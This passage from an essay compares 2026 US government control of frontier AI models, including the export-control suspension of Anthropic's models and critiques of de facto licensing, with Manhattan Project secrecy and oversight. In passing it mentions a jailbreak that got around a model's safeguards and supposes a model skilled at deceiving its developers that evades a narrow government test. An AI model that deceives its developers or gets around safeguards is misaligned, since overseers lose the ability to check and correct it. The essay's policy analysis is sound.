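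An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The White House called off a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders phoned to object. They worried, among other things, that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 was the public version, with limits on questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to shut off both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials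 had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and said the technique had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*). On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared the model for a wide release.

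Critics with quite different politics now call this a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing system in June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step amounts to a licence but argues that the steps together do. The description fits June and July, when two companies needed the government's agreement to offer their best models to the public. Whether it still fits depends partly on seven pages that outsiders cannot read.

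The legal basis is also doubtful. Just Security argues that Trump could not have imposed a licence without a statute authorising it, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review finds export law "a strained fit" for what Commerce did. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials acted less from fear of the model than from a desire to punish the company, which had quarrelled with them over military uses of its AI. That motive is hard to prove, and the secrecy of the rules makes it hard to rule out.

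### Guarding the weights

A model's weights are the part most worth stealing, and a government can require companies to protect them without hiding the rest. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule barred exports of the most powerful models' weights to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. In most of the world, only companies from the most trusted countries could store these weights, in data centres that met strict standards for computer, physical and personnel security. The rule did not apply to weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

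On 5 June 2026 Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this help could include joint testing and technical support. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. Fuchs exploited the same weakness at Los Alamos, where secrets were gathered in one place.

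None of these measures requires a company to keep its models' capabilities secret. A government could try to impose that secrecy by classifying AI research, as it classifies the design of nuclear weapons. It would then have to stop researchers from publishing, and American courts treat publications as protected speech. Secrecy would also do little about models whose weights are already public, because developers lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

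The June directive resembled Groves's methods more closely than any rule about data centres did, because it cut off some of Anthropic's own employees from the company's best models over their nationality. Groves was also suspicious of foreigners, but he needed refugee scientists to build the bomb.

### The few who see the strongest models

Today's AI projects most resemble the Manhattan Project of 1945 in how companies handle their unreleased models. For some time before a release, only people the company chooses can use its best model, and they judge whether it is safe. Everyone else, including the president, relies largely on what these people report, much as Truman relied on Stimson and Stimson relied on Groves.

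Two gaps in the June order leave this mostly unchanged. The classified test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at AI research, or at deceiving its developers, might not qualify. Developers also give the government access only in the weeks before they plan to release a model to others. A company that kept its best model for its own use, which is the situation Kokotajlo fears most, might never give it access. The secret framework may go further than the order, but nobody outside can check.

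In a discussion organised with a Washington think tank, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory reports of serious incidents, powers to investigate them, and more information about how companies use their models internally. Groves's superiors had the authority to demand all of this from him but seldom did.

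### What outsiders can check

The comparison is weak in other ways. Anthropic published its objections to the June directive the day it received it, whereas the Chicago scientists' petition stayed secret for twelve years. Employees can also resign and criticise their company in public, as Jacob Coxon did in September, although those who stay may risk their jobs by speaking out.

Competition also helps outsiders check claims about AI models. Anthropic could answer the government's claim about Fable 5 by noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same kinds of flaws, and anyone with access to both models could test this. Outsiders had no rival bomb to compare with Groves's. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are also competing.

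Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic also let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spend a total of thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The bomb received far less outside scrutiny. But Anthropic chose to allow this testing, and testing safeguards is different from deciding whether to build or release the model. Conner wonders whether the secret framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. If it does, it could exclude the British testers.

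An AI model is used continuously, unlike a bomb dropped in a single attack. Two experts quoted by Gibbons say nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a tool that anyone can use and improve. Any harm comes after the release, when some users misuse the model, so a company can learn from early misuse and change or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours when Commerce told it to. But a president also has no single order to refuse. Responsibility is spread over many small decisions, and Wellerstein thinks something similar happened even with the bomb.

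### If AI does the research

Groves could keep most of his workers ignorant of the bomb, but the scientists designing it had to know, and they worked faster when they could talk to each other. AI systems already do part of the research at AI companies. If they did most of the research, a project could avoid this conflict between secrecy and speed, since thousands of copies of a model could exchange results while very few people saw those results.

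Some people would still have to know about the project, because somebody has to set the goals, pay for the computing, guard the weights and decide whether to trust the results. Chip makers and electricity companies would know that a large data centre existed, but not what ran in it. Nobody knows how small the informed group could become, but it could plausibly be much smaller than the staff of Los Alamos. A smaller group would contain fewer potential spies, but a thief could still do great damage by copying the weights.

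A project in which AI models did the research would also have fewer potential critics. In 1945 almost all the organised dissent came from scientists whose work the Manhattan Project had needed. A company that used models for this work would have less reason to listen to its scientists, and it could retrain or replace a model that generated objections. AI systems could also help to review the work, perhaps more thoroughly than people could, but the project's leaders would still decide what the systems reviewed and who read their reports. Rules that require a company to tell outsiders about its internal systems would therefore become more important as the company relied less on human staff.

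### Which lessons carry over

While private companies control AI, the most useful lesson is that people in authority need their own sources of information. A company's board or a government official who reads only the company's account of a model is in much the same position as Groves's superiors. The fate of Szilard's petition suggests that staff also need a way to raise safety concerns without going through the managers they are criticising. The lessons about hiding a project's existence from Congress apply much less to companies that advertise their products.

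Britain's right of consent is the closest precedent for licensing, but it gave Britain little control because Churchill did not know the plan. A licensing agency would have little more control if it saw a model only shortly before release or had no staff able to test it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model only temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule them. The growth of the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons suggests that Congress should set these limits early, before everyone gets used to the president deciding alone.

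The distinction between a licensed industry and a state project may also become less clear. Ackerman argues that AI companies are already "embedding" themselves in the security state, and the June memorandum on national security directs agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff.

Nearly all the lessons of the Manhattan Project would apply to a state-run AI project. The person who runs the project should not also draft the orders to use what it produces, as Groves did. The president would have to approve each major use of a new system separately, after hearing from a group whose only job was to look for alternatives, to avoid another open-ended strike order. The project would be hard to hide completely. Congress already knows what AI is, and if the leading companies stopped releasing models and their researchers stopped publishing, other governments would probably infer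 that a secret project was under way, as Soviet physicists did during the war.
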